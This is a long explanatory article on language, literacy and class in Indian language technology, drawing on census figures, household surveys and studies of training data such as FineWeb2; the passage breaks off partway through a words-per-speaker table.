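# Language, literacy and class in Indian language technology

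## India's languages, social class and the technology in question

Language technology is software that handles human speech and writing, for example by turning a spoken question into text, translating a notice, reading a page aloud or answering in a chat. In India, governments, charities and companies have promoted it as a way to reach people who cannot easily read a form or type in English. It works best in English, Hindi and a few other large languages. Critics argue that poorer Indians get the worst service because they more often speak other languages. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how India counts its languages, who can read and go online, and how developers train the software on a language.

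### From 19,569 names to 121 languages

Nearly everyone cites figures from the 2011 census. Enumerators asked for each person's mother tongue, meaning the language the person's mother spoke to them in childhood. They were told to write down whatever name the respondent gave, without disputing it or deciding whether it was a dialect of another language.

In *Language* (2018), the Office of the Registrar General, India, describes how it processed the 19,569 different names that enumerators recorded for people's mother tongues. The office checked and merged these into 1,369 "rationalised" mother tongues, and put 1,474 names that it could not classify into a residual category. It then grouped the rationalised mother tongues into languages and listed the 121 that had at least 10,000 speakers across the country. Of these, 22 are scheduled languages, which are listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's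 constitution, and the other 99 are non-scheduled.

By this count, 96.71% of Indians have a scheduled language as their mother tongue. The figure depends heavily on how the census groups mother tongues. It counts 528.3 million people under Hindi, but only 322.2 million of them answered "Hindi". The other 206 million gave one of dozens of other names, and without them the scheduled share would fall to roughly 80%.

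| Mother tongue or language | Speakers in 2011 | Place in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 50.6 million | Under Hindi |
| Chhattisgarhi | 16.2 million | Under Hindi |
| Maithili | 13.6 million | Scheduled language |
| Bhili | 10.4 million | Non-scheduled language |
| Gondi | 3.0 million | Non-scheduled language |
| English | 260,000 | Non-scheduled language |
| Sanskrit | 25,000 | Scheduled language |

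A language's number of speakers does not determine whether it is scheduled or has its own entry among the census's 121 languages. Bhojpuri has more speakers than Kannada, Malayalam or Punjabi, each of which is a scheduled language and the main language of a state, and Chhattisgarhi has more than Assamese. Neither Bhojpuri nor Chhattisgarhi has its own entry, but Maithili, a neighbour of Bhojpuri in Bihar with fewer speakers than either, joined the schedule in 2004. *From Counting Languages to Counting on Language in India*, by the linguist Ayesha Kidwai, argues that the modern census groups mother tongues by their constitutional status alone. Kidwai notes that George Grierson, who ran the colonial government's survey of Indian languages from the 1890s, also objected to how the census grouped languages. He complained that officials used "Hindi" for languages that "should not all be grouped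 together under one name".

The Hindi total also includes 16.7 million people under "Others", a label that the census office explains as mother tongues with fewer than 10,000 speakers each. That explanation cannot account for all of them. Only 1,099 of the rationalised mother tongues fall below the threshold, and even if every one belonged to Hindi, together they would have fewer than 11 million speakers. The Hindi figure is therefore a somewhat unreliable basis for estimating how many people a Hindi system can serve.

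Many Indians speak more than their mother tongue. Many Bhojpuri speakers, for example, also know Hindi. *Intersections between heritage, multilingualism, and education* (2025), a study of students entering an engineering institute in Mumbai, cites census figures in which 26% of Indians are bilingual and 7% are trilingual. It reports that about 12% of the population speaks English, nearly all as a second or third language.

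No newer language figures exist. The government postponed the 2021 census because of the pandemic, and its replacement is now under way. *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that door-to-door counting was to begin on 1 December 2026 in Uttar Pradesh, Goa, Uttarakhand and Punjab, and will run from 25 January to 28 February 2027 in most of the country. The count in Manipur has no date. Enumerators will ask for mother tongue, other languages known, literacy and digital literacy, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste* (2026). They will also record everyone's caste, for the first time since Independence. If the census office publishes caste and language together, researchers will be able to see directly much that they now have to infer. This could take years, since the 2011 language tables came out in 2018.

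### What official standing brings

According to Kidwai, the benefits of a place in the Eighth Schedule include central government support for a language's literature, and eligibility as a medium of secondary schooling and of national competitive examinations. Speakers of 38 more languages have asked for inclusion. Separate rules govern the languages used in administration. Article 343 of the constitution provides for Hindi alongside English in central government business, and Article 345 lets each state legislature choose its own official language or languages. English therefore has more official weight than almost any scheduled language, even though it is not in the schedule.

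Schools follow much the same hierarchy. *Intersections between heritage, multilingualism, and education* cites the psychologist Ajit Mohanty, who counted 81 languages in use for teaching in 1970. Now 31 are used in the early grades, 21 in the later school years and 18 in the last two years of high school. Most universities and colleges teach almost entirely in English.

The India Forum's *The Pedagogical Problems of the Census* (2020) argues that public schools cannot teach in an unrecognised language. That claim is too strong, because only 22 languages are scheduled, so at least nine of the 31 languages used in the early grades, including English, must be unscheduled. The article's broader concern is better supported. It cites a 2005 estimate that nearly a quarter of primary pupils face moderate to severe learning disadvantages because of their language background. A 2009 national school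 survey is much more encouraging, with about 87% of primary schools teaching in the mother tongue. Both figures can be right if the survey counted Hindi as the mother tongue of Bhojpuri-speaking children.

Official use matters for software because it generates text. A language used in government and schools accumulates laws, notices, textbooks, exam papers and newspapers, and people who learned to write it at school go on to write it online. From here on, a "mainstream" language is one with both official standing and plentiful data, chiefly English, Hindi and the main languages of large states. A "low-resource" language has little text or transcribed speech available for training. Even a language with fifty million speakers can be low-resource if they do most of their writing in another one.

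### Class, caste and access

Class here means a person's social and economic position, as measured by income, assets, schooling or occupation. A caste is a hereditary group with a traditional rank relative to other groups. Class and caste overlap heavily, but there are poor people in high-ranking castes and prosperous people in low-ranking ones. Indian surveys rarely publish results by individual caste, and instead use four administrative categories that exist for affirmative action: Scheduled Castes (communities once treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and everyone else. The President designates Scheduled Tribes by notification under Article 342, and only Parliament can change the list afterwards. Prokerala's *No proposal for granting ST status to any community in Delhi* (2026) gives the criteria, which date from 1965 and include distinctive culture, geographical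 isolation, and social and economic backwardness. Despite the shared word, a group's "scheduled" status is unrelated to whether its language is scheduled. The Eighth Schedule includes some tribal languages, such as Santali, but not others, such as Gondi.

Official surveys count people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence, with understanding, in any language, as Data For India's *Literacy in India* explains. This is a low bar, and many people who meet it would still struggle with a bank form. By this measure, 80.9% of Indians aged seven and over were literate in 2023–24, according to labour force survey figures that a minister gave Parliament, reported in Lokmat Times' *Literacy rate among Muslims 79.5 per cent, other religions 80.9* (2025). The same survey put literacy among Scheduled Tribes at 73.4%, up from 59% in the 2011 census, according to the Ministry of Tribal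 Affairs' *Tribal Welfare Schemes* (2025). Age matters at least as much as social group. Data For India finds that more than half of those who cannot read are over 50, and that illiteracy has almost disappeared among children and teenagers.

Internet access has spread faster than was assumed in many older studies. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) reports that 86.3% of households had a connection (83.3% in rural areas and 91.6% in towns and cities). Individual use is lower and much more uneven.

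| People aged 15 and over, early 2025 | Used the internet in the past three months | Own a mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Rural women | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Rural men | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| Urban women | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Urban men | 85.5% | 90.0% |

More rural women go online than own a phone, so some of them must be using somebody else's. Household figures don't show this sharing and overstate individual access, while subscription figures understate it. The survey suggests that about a third of rural people aged 15 and over were offline in early 2025. The Week's *India crosses 1.09 billion internet users, but the rural digital divide persists* (2026) concludes that half of rural India is offline, after reporting 48.31 internet subscriptions per 100 rural people in March 2026, against 126.80 in urban areas. But subscriptions don't correspond to users, because one person can hold two and a family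 can share one.

*Unplugged and Unseen*, from CEDA, an economic data centre at Ashoka University, breaks the same survey down by social group. In rural areas, 78.4% of Scheduled Tribe households had internet at home, against 86.4% of households in the "everyone else" category, which the centre treats as roughly equivalent to the upper castes. This eight-point gap is modest beside the 28-point gap between rural women and urban men, and it does not directly measure differences in income. Researchers who lack a measure of class often use another recorded trait as a proxy. Caste category can serve this purpose, and critics suggest that mother tongue can too.

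### How the software learns

Nobody writes out the rules of Hindi for a modern speech recogniser or language model. Developers build both from examples.

Speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text. Developers start with recordings and transcripts typed by people. A program slices each recording into pieces a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each piece has at each pitch. These measurements go into a neural network, which is in effect a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The network produces a probability for each letter or piece of a word. At first the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The training program compares the output with the transcript, calculates whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have made the correct text more probable, and makes that small change. It repeats this over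 hundreds or thousands of hours of speech. By the end, the network usually produces the right text for new recordings too, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on. Developers need fewer transcripts if they first train the network to fill in hidden stretches of untranscribed audio, but they still need some.

A speech recognition network can make errors when speech doesn't resemble its training recordings. To say "I am going", a man would say *main ja raha hoon* in Hindi but might say *ham jaat bani* in Bhojpuri. A network trained only on Hindi has learned only Hindi words and spellings, so it will tend to output the Hindi words that sound closest. An elderly voice, a cheap handset or a noisy street can cause similar errors in Hindi if the training recordings had none of them.

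A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue it, which lets it answer questions, translate and write. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language models read and write in tokens, and their use is usually priced by the token. The network takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Bihar is", the token for "Patna" should get a high probability. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's numbers, repeating this over trillions of tokens for the largest models. No one has to transcribe anything, because the correct next token is already in the text. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

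Some of what a language model learns in one language carries over to related ones. A model trained on very little Bhojpuri text can often make sense of a Bhojpuri question by using what it learned from Hindi, but the quality of its answer has to be tested. Voice helplines commonly combine speech recognition with a language model. The recogniser transcribes the caller's question, the language model drafts a reply and a third program speaks it. If the recogniser gets the question wrong, the language model may give a fluent answer to a question the caller didn't ask.

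The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted and N the number spoken. Suppose a caller says "my ration card has not come this month", referring to the card that entitles a household to subsidised grain, and the software writes "my Russian card has come this month too". It has substituted "Russian" for "ration", deleted "not" and inserted "too". The caller spoke eight words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100%. If the software turns a two-word reply into five wrong words, it makes two substitutions and three insertions, a rate of 250%. The formula also gives every word the same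 weight. Deleting "not" reverses the caller's meaning and inserting "too" does little harm, but each adds 12.5 percentage points.

Systems that favour mainstream languages do not necessarily serve poorer people worse as a result. Suppose a speech recogniser gets one word in ten wrong in Hindi and four in ten in Bhojpuri. This large gap between languages would be a gap between classes only if Bhojpuri speakers are poorer and cannot get round the problem by speaking Hindi to the machine. A low average error rate in Hindi also would not guarantee that the system understands a Hindi-speaking labourer as well as a Hindi-speaking lawyer.

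## Interviews and household surveys: how far language and literacy stand for class

The claim that language stands for class in Indian software rests largely on interviews. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, as well as news reports, policy papers and earlier research on automated systems already in use in the country. The team, all at Google, asked whether the usual tests for unfair software would work in India, since researchers had designed them around Western categories such as race. They concluded that the tests mostly would not.

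A table in their paper lists groups that software may treat unfairly, the traits that can stand in for each group, and the harms that may follow. Class has five proxies: the languages a person speaks and writes, mother tongue, literacy, owning a smartphone or a basic phone, and living in a village or a town. The harms listed for class are "linguistic bias towards mainstream languages", models that favour middle-class users, and little or no internet access.

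Eleven of the 36 experts were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. The rest came from the social sciences and journalism. Twenty-four lived in India and nine in the United States. All had spent between 10 and 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The team found them partly through personal contacts and kept recruiting until new interviews stopped adding themes. They interviewed each expert for an hour, by video and in English.

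Interviews like these can reveal problems that a statistician working from a dataset would miss. Respondents described women who borrow phones, so that one number's history mixes several people's activity. They also described heads of household who answer surveys for the women of the house, and whose answers are then recorded as the women's own. One computer scientist pointed out that the same proxy can mean opposite things in different parts of the country. A motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but "If rural, you're the richest in town."

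The interviews cannot show how closely language and class go together. The paper does not report how many experts mentioned mother tongue, and the table mixes what they said with statistics and published research. The team also chose people who already worked on injustice, so agreement among them is weak evidence of how common a problem is. Some of the background is also out of date. The paper reports that half of Indians are offline, but internet access has since spread a good deal.

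The table also lists language as a proxy for caste and religion, and mother tongue as a proxy for ethnicity. This makes it hard to use language to measure class. If an app does badly in Santali, the people it fails are mostly tribal, often poor and often far from a city, and the score alone is not enough to separate these factors.

In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) applied the programme to language technology but dropped class, keeping region, caste, gender, religion, disability and sexual orientation. They explain in a footnote that they see class as running through the other categories, not as a fixed trait of a person. This is a defensible way to choose categories, but it left class without a test of its own.

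The closest Bhatt and colleagues come to testing for class is an experiment on dialect. They used a dataset that Dorottya Demszky and colleagues built in 2021, which pairs 266 English sentences containing features common in Indian English, such as "I was there yesterday only", with equivalents that lack the feature. They ran both versions through a program that scores text as positive or negative. Some features raised the scores and others lowered them, with no overall direction. Because the experiment compares Indian English with Western English, it doesn't show whether the program treats a labourer's English differently from a lawyer's. Bhatt and colleagues say that researchers still lack the resources to connect dialect features with social groups inside India. They name uneven performance across Indian languages as a barrier to equal access, but their own tests are all in English.

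### Three uses of "proxy"

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for three different things, and evidence for one easily gets quoted in support of another.

An auditor may use language to estimate class. Suppose a company has no record of its users' incomes but knows which language each of them chose. The auditor compares error rates by language and reads the result as a comparison between classes. This works only to the extent that rich and poor people speak different languages. With two languages, and a system that serves rich and poor speakers of each language equally well, the sum is:

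class gap = (P − R) × (B − H)

Here P is the share of poor users who speak Bhojpuri and R the share of rich users who do, while B and H are the system's error rates in Bhojpuri and Hindi. If the error rates are 40% and 10%, as in the earlier example, and 30% of poor users and 20% of rich users speak Bhojpuri, a gap of 30 percentage points between the languages becomes a gap of 3 points between the classes. The formula does not include any difference in service between poor and rich Hindi speakers.

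A system may also infer class from language by itself. Sambasivan and colleagues describe lending apps that assess borrowers with no credit history by their text messages, calls and contacts. Popular apps favoured users who phoned their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts stored or played car-racing games. None of these signals is a language, but a model that uses text messages could learn that people who write in English repay more often, and charge everyone else more, even if it processed every language accurately.

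A system may also work badly in a language whose speakers are poorer. This harms whoever speaks the language, even if nobody infers anything about them. It is a class harm only if those speakers are poorer on average and cannot easily switch to another language. A prosperous Gondi speaker would get the same bad service as a poor one. An auditor who assumed that every Gondi speaker was poor would therefore be wrong about some of them, but most of the harm would still fall on poor people.

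All these arguments depend on a measured link between language and class, which household surveys can provide. The surveys have covered English in the most detail.

### English by wealth and schooling

The starkest figures come from a 2019 survey sponsored by the Lok Foundation, in which 41% of the rich could speak English, against less than 2% of the poor, according to Newslaundry (2023). Vaishnav and Kapur (2014) describe the Lok surveys as a multi-year panel on Indians' attitudes, with fieldwork by CMIE, an economic data company. Statista's *Share of English speakers by region India 2019* (2019), which appears to draw on the same survey, gives the question as "Do you speak English?" and notes that its source did not specify the number of respondents. Without that number or the income lines for "rich" and "poor", these second-hand percentages are best taken as rough.

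The share of English speakers in the whole sample limits how large the rich group can be. About 6% of respondents claimed to speak English, according to Vishal (2025), in *Indianisation of English as a Language*. If 2% of everyone outside the rich group spoke it, the same rate as among the poor, the rich would be about 10% of the sample. Even if nobody else spoke it, they would be no more than 15%, so the 41% rate among the rich describes only a small group at the top of Indian society.

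Other surveys find more English speakers. *The Returns to English-Language Skills in India* (Azam, Chin and Prakash, 2010) uses the 2005 India Human Development Survey, which covered 41,554 households across almost the whole country. One adult in five reported speaking English, 4% fluently and 16% a little. The 2011 census found just over 10%, according to the website The History of English. English is unlikely to have shrunk from 20% of adults to 6% while schooling spread, so the questions probably account for most of the difference. Someone who knows a few phrases may choose "a little" when an interviewer offers it, but answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

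| Adults aged 18 to 65 in 2005 | Speak at least a little English |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 89% |
| 10 to 14 years of schooling | 56% |
| 5 to 9 years | 11% |
| Less than 5 years | Almost none |
| Urban | 35% |
| Rural | 14% |
| Men | 26% |
| Women | 14% |

These figures, from Azam and colleagues, suggest that a person's English mainly reflects how long they stayed at school. Almost nobody in India learns it at home. Fluency also varies by caste. High-caste Hindus are about 20% of the population but 43% of fluent English speakers, according to *English Language Fluency Augments Income and Reduces Inequity in India*, which uses a household survey by the National Council of Applied Economic Research.

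English may be becoming a weaker marker of class among young people. In 2005, 25% of adults under 36 spoke some English, compared with 13% of those over 50. The government of Telangana, a southern state, surveyed every caste in 2024–25. ThePrint's *47 per cent youth across 56 major castes studied in English medium* (2026) reports that an average of 47% of people under 30 across 56 major castes had studied in English. The Malas, a Scheduled Caste, matched that average, but the share still ranged from 11% among the Kolams, a Scheduled Tribe, to 72% among Brahmins and Komatis.

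Children can be taught in English, or taught English as a subject, without learning it. Azam and colleagues cite a trial in Indian primary schools in which only 10% of second and third graders could pick out the right picture when they heard an English word from the official syllabus.

### English, pay and status

Azam and colleagues wanted to know how much of an English speaker's higher wage comes from English itself. Among men in paid work, those with no English earned 10 rupees an hour on average, those with a little earned 23 and those who were fluent earned 42. But fluent men also had more schooling and more often lived in cities. The economists therefore estimated an equation of this form:

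log wage = a + b × English + c × schooling + d × ability + other traits

The coefficient b is the wage difference that remains between men who are alike in the other respects. "Ability" means a man's result in the examination at the end of tenth grade and whether he ever failed or repeated a year. "Other traits" include age, caste category and district. Adding schooling alone cut the estimate by more than half. With all the controls included, fluent men earned 34% more than men with no English, and men with a little English earned 13% more.

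The fourfold raw difference is the better guide for an auditor who wants to guess a man's position from his English, because it includes everything that tends to come with English. The 34% is an estimate of what the language itself adds, and it is much too small to separate rich from poor. Even that may not be purely the effect of English, because a confident, well-connected man may both speak better English and get a better job, and an exam grade captures only some of that. But people also misjudge their own English, which tends to push such estimates down. Azam and colleagues think this misjudgment has the larger effect, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

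The wage gain from speaking English also varied with men's caste, age and schooling. Fluency raised the wages of high-caste men by 39% and those of Scheduled Caste men by 21%. Among men under 36, those with degrees gained 40%, while those who had not finished secondary school gained nothing. A lender's model that gave every English speaker the same bonus would therefore overrate young English speakers who left school early.

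Wage data leave out most Indian women, because only 21% were in paid employment in the 2005 sample. In *English Language Premium in a Marriage Market*, Miyamoto and Bedi (2024) looked instead for a social reward for English. They put 48 invented profiles of middle-class, Hindi-speaking women in Delhi on a matrimonial website. The profiles covered every combination of two castes, three levels of education and four incomes. Each combination had two versions that differed only in whether they indicated strong English, so any difference in the response must come from the mention of English.

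Profiles with strong English drew 20% more views and 38% more expressions of interest. The researchers then used each profile to approach eight real men, 384 in all. Strong English did not change the men's overall acceptance rate, but it raised the rate for lower-caste women by 13 percentage points, and by 14.3 points when the men were upper-caste.

This experiment shows that people treat English as a sign of status even when income, schooling and caste are all listed. It does not measure who speaks English, and because it holds income fixed, it cannot show how English varies with wealth. The finding is relevant to systems that infer class from language, because recommendation software learns from what users click. If a matrimonial site trained its rankings on these men's choices, it would tend to rank English speakers higher, even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

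### What speaking English reveals, in odds

The Lok Foundation figures make it possible to work out how much an auditor learns from knowing whether someone speaks English. The calculation uses odds. If a group has 100 rich people and 900 poor people, the odds that a person picked at random is rich are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Each new fact about the person multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (share of the rich with the trait ÷ share of the poor with the trait)

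The ratio is about 20 (41 ÷ 2) for speaking English and about 0.6 (59 ÷ 98) for not speaking it.

| Out of 1,000 people | Speak English | Do not speak English |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rich | 41 | 59 |
| 900 poor | 18 | 882 |

A person chosen at random from the 1,000 has a 10% chance of being rich. The chance is 69% among the 59 English speakers and 6% among the 941 others, so the auditor learns a lot from finding that someone speaks English but very little from finding that they don't. If the auditor classed everyone without English as poor, the auditor would put 59 of the 100 rich people in the wrong group.

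Whether someone speaks English is therefore somewhat useful for identifying privileged users but nearly useless for identifying disadvantaged ones, who are the focus of most audits. A company that reports good results for "non-English speakers" may be describing a group that includes most of the rich.

The figure of 20 is fragile because so few of the poor speak English. If 4% of them did instead of 2%, the ratio would fall to about 10, and if only 1% did, it would rise to 41. The 0.6 would hardly change in either case. The example also leaves out everyone between rich and poor, and including them makes English a weaker sign of wealth. If the rich were 5% of the Lok sample, they would make up about a third of its English speakers, and the rest would be less wealthy.

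### Tribal mother tongues and schooling

People learn English after their mother tongue, so knowing it naturally goes with money and schooling. Critics of language technology, however, are usually talking about mother tongues. The best evidence that a mother tongue can hold people back concerns the Scheduled Tribes. In 2001, 47% of them were literate, compared with 65% of all Indians, and 10% had completed secondary school, compared with 24%.

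Jain, Kumar and Somanathan, in *Linguistic distance and education achievement among the Scheduled Tribes of India*, asked whether tribes did worse at school where their mother tongues were further from the main language of the state. They measured distance by counting the steps on a language family tree from one language up to a shared ancestor and down to the other. Duruwa, a Dravidian language, is 11 steps from Hindi. The study covers 258 tribes with 527 mother tongues in 204 districts. For each tribe in each district, they averaged the distance over the mother tongues its members reported in 1961 and compared that average with schooling in 2001. They controlled for how well each tribe does across all districts, how well tribal people do in each district, and how many of the tribe's members in the district could read in 1961.

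Greater linguistic distance went with lower literacy, lower completion at every stage from primary school to university, and more people learning a second language. Controlling for second-language learning made the estimated harm slightly larger, moving the coefficient for literacy from −0.036 to −0.042, because people partly make up for a distant mother tongue by learning another language. The coefficients are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. If the coefficient for second languages were the effect of a single step on the language tree, it would imply that more than 100% of people in the most distant groups speak a second language, so distance must be measured on a different scale.

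The comparison is partly within tribes, and a typical tribe in the study had six mother tongues. This suggests that mother tongue provides information that the label "Scheduled Tribe" does not. But the data describe groups, and a group with a distant language may also live further from schools and roads than its neighbours in the same district.

In *Language and learning in ethnically mixed communities*, Kumar, Somanathan and Vasishth (2020) looked more closely at individual children in one village in Katihar district, Bihar. They tested 267 children from the village's two public schools, where teaching is in Hindi. Each child solved four mazes, which need almost no language, and took tests in mathematics and Hindi. The study used the maze score as a measure of the child's general ability and home advantages. If language holds a child back, the child should do worse in mathematics and Hindi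 than expected from the maze score.

Children who spoke Santali at home fell short of Hindi speakers by 15 to 16 percentage points. Children who spoke Kurux, the language of the Oraon tribe, showed no clear shortfall, even though Kurux, like Santali, is unrelated to Hindi. Nearly all the Santhals lived in two hamlets of their own, while the Oraons shared a hamlet with neighbours who spoke languages close to Hindi. When the researchers added a measure of this isolation to the equation, the shortfall for Santali speakers disappeared.

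They conclude that isolation causes the harm and that mixing with Hindi speakers may help children more than lessons in their mother tongue. Data on 267 children don't quite support this. Only the Santhals are highly isolated in this village, so the equation can barely separate the effect of isolation from that of speaking Santali, and the estimates are very imprecise. Still, the comparison with the Oraons makes it harder to defend inferring disadvantage simply from which language someone speaks.

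The same study recorded what each head of household did for a living. Casual labourers were the poorest people in the village.

| Group | Families | Main language at home | Head does casual labour | Head's schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musahar | 11 | Angika or a related language | 82% | 1.7 years |
| Santhal | 49 | Santali | 69% | 2.8 years |
| Oraon | 45 | Kurux | 60% | 2.2 years |
| Teli | 15 | Angika or a related language | 60% | 4.9 years |
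| Muslim | 21 | Hindi | 33% | 3.3 years |
| Turi | 26 | Angika or a related language | 31% | 2.0 years |
| Mahaldar | 11 | Angika or a related language | 27% | 4.2 years |

Tribal families were poorer than most of their neighbours, so mother tongue partly indicates class here. But the Musahars, a Scheduled Caste, were more often casual labourers than either tribe, and they spoke the same languages as the much better-off Mahaldars. An auditor who knew only which languages people spoke would group the Musahars with the Mahaldars. Each of these two groups had only 11 families, but the problem would remain in a larger village.

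### Literacy as a sign of class

Sambasivan and colleagues also list literacy as a proxy for class, and surveys partly support this. The education chapter of the India Human Development Survey (IHDS, 2020) reports that in 2005 literacy was higher in richer households, in big cities and among forward castes. Literacy rose in all social groups, but the differences between them persisted in every generation.

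Age and sex made an even larger difference. Among people aged 60 and over, 54% of men but only 19% of women could read and write a sentence. Among children aged 10 to 14, 92% of boys and 88% of girls could. The 81% of older women who could not cannot all have been poor. If older women were spread evenly between the richer and poorer halves of households, more than a third of the illiterate women would have come from the richer half, even if none of the women in the poorer half could read.

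A voice service for people who cannot read will reach many elderly women in comfortable homes, some of whom have a literate grandchild nearby. Literacy is a more useful sign of class for an auditor among young people, because few of them are illiterate and those few have usually missed the schooling that nearly everyone else their age had.

The official test of literacy also fails to identify people who read badly. IHDS interviewers gave a short reading test to children aged 8 to 11, nearly all of whom had completed at least a year of school. Only a third could read a one-page story, and 11% could not recognise letters. Interviewers missed more poor children than rich ones, so actual reading levels were probably lower. Those children are now about 30, and many will have become better readers since.

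### Rich and poor in one language

Most Indians share a mother tongue with people much richer and much poorer than themselves. A mill owner and a mill hand in Ahmedabad may both speak Gujarati, and the same goes for Tamil in Chennai and Hindi in Delhi. Miyamoto and Bedi could give their Hindi-speaking profiles four different incomes, all of them plausible. For a speech recogniser, differences among Gujarati speakers in accent, vocabulary and phone quality may matter as much to class as the difference between Gujarati and English, but only testing it on speakers with different incomes can show whether they do.

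*Is language a bridge or a barrier?* (Sharma and Jayakumar, 2025) provides something close to a national check. It combines the 2015–16 and 2019–21 rounds of the National Family Health Survey, with data on about 1.4 million women aged 15 to 49. Of these women, 15% had a mother tongue different from the most common language in their district. If speaking a different language from the majority were closely tied to poverty, these women should be much poorer than the rest.

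These women are slightly poorer. About 24% are in the poorest fifth of households, against 19% of other women, and 17% are in the richest fifth, against 18%. The five-point gap in the poorest fifth is a weak basis for inferring anyone's class from their language. The paper's table appears to have its column headings reversed for these figures. The headings as printed would make over 40% of the whole sample tribal, compared with about 9% of India's population.

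However, the check has a serious gap in its coverage of smaller languages. The survey records only official languages, so it counts Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers, and the researchers excluded the roughly 8% of women whose mother tongue was recorded as "other". That group would include speakers of Gondi and Bhili, which have no official standing. The finding of a weak link between language and wealth therefore applies only to the larger languages. The studies of tribal schooling suggest the link is stronger among the smaller ones.

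Distance from Hindi does not always go with disadvantage, either. Azam and colleagues cite work by the economist Gauri Kartini Shastry, who found that districts whose mother tongues were less like Hindi attracted more jobs in information technology. Shastry's explanation is that people whose language is close to Hindi tend to learn Hindi as their second language, while others tend to choose English. Tamil is about as far from Hindi as Gondi is, but Tamil has the support of a state, a school system and a large software industry.

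Migration makes language an even weaker proxy for class. More people leave the Hindi-speaking states than move into them, and the states with other languages gain, according to The Hindu's *Is Hindi or English beneficial as the link language?*, which uses the 2011 census. A building worker from Bihar speaks the language used in every government office there, but after a move to Chennai, staff at the local ration shop may not understand it. National statistics still place the worker in the best-served language group after English, along with a bank manager who moves from Delhi to Chennai.

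People also learn new languages for work, while their recorded mother tongue stays the same. Azam and colleagues cite a study which found that minority-language speakers became bilingual faster in districts where factory employment grew faster. Census figures on mother tongue can therefore be a better guide to a family's past than to the language someone would now use to call a helpline.

The same language barrier may affect poor households more than rich ones. Sharma and Jayakumar compared vaccination rates by how far a mother's language was from the main language of her district, on a scale from 0 (the same language) to 1 (unrelated languages), controlling for wealth, schooling, caste and religion. For the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, going from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall of 8.8 percentage points in the poorer three-fifths of households and 3.8 points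 in the richer two-fifths. Wealthier households were less affected for six of the eight treatments studied. The researchers suggest that richer families can turn to private doctors.

This is the strongest support in the surveys for treating failure in a language as a class harm, because it does not depend on the language's speakers being poorer than anyone else. It is not conclusive, because when the researchers compared households with similar housing and possessions, using a simpler yes-or-no measure of language mismatch, only one of the eight differences in vaccination was still clearly distinguishable from chance.

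## Counts of text and recorded speech: why some languages are served worse

If the same language barrier harms poor households more than rich ones, it matters which languages software handles badly. Developers build speech recognisers and language models from examples of text and recorded speech, so a natural first step is counting the examples in each language.

### From the classroom to the training data

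People tend to write online in the language they learned to write at school, so a Bhojpuri speaker from Bihar will usually post reviews and complaints in Hindi. Marathi speakers learn to write their mother tongue, but they often switch to English at university and at work. Education South Asia's *Adoption of Natural Language Processing in Education* adds that schools largely ignore tribal languages such as Santali and Kokborok, and that languages without official recognition often have no written text.

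Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program must first identify the language of each page, usually by comparing short runs of letters with those typical of each language it has learned. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program with no label for a language either loses pages in that language or files them under another. The program used for several older collections had labels for 176 languages, while the one used for FineWeb2, an open collection in more than 1,000 languages, has 1,880. It also gives each page a confidence score, and the team dropped pages with low scores. Scores tend to be lower for closely related languages, so a Bhojpuri page may well be dropped or labelled as Hindi.

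Some of the mistakes are large. FineWeb2's list of its 80 biggest languages shows 506 million words of Middle High German, which died out around 1500. Most of this must be text in some other language, or not text at all. The list shows only 334 million words of Odia, the main language of a state with over 40 million people, and does not include Bhojpuri.

The text available in the smallest languages covers a narrow range of subjects. FineWeb2 contains 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model will learn little from such text about ration cards or crop insurance.

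*Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that developers who supported only one Indian language chose Hindi. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, supported seven languages besides English, and Hindi was the only Indian one.

### How much text each language has

FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, holds over 14 trillion words, while FineWeb2 holds 11.17 billion words of Hindi. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, gives this comparison as a reason to train on text machine-translated from English.

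The ratio is about 1,250 to 1, but it probably exaggerates the gap in distinct text. FineWeb removes duplicate pages only within each snapshot of the web, while FineWeb2 removes them across all snapshots. A page that stayed online for years can therefore count many times in English but only once in Hindi. Common Crawl itself allows a rough check. Penedo and colleagues report that about 40% of its documents are in English, and *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* puts the combined share of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati at about 0.5% of its data. That is a ratio of 80 to 1, compared with about 620 to 1 for the same six languages in the cleaned collections. Even the lower ratio is for six languages that together have over 800 million speakers.

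Dividing the FineWeb2 counts by the number of speakers in the 2011 census shows that Indian languages also differ from one another.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Speakers in India, 2011 | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 1.05 billion | 34.8 million | 30 |
| Hindi | 11.17 billion | 528.3 million | 21 |
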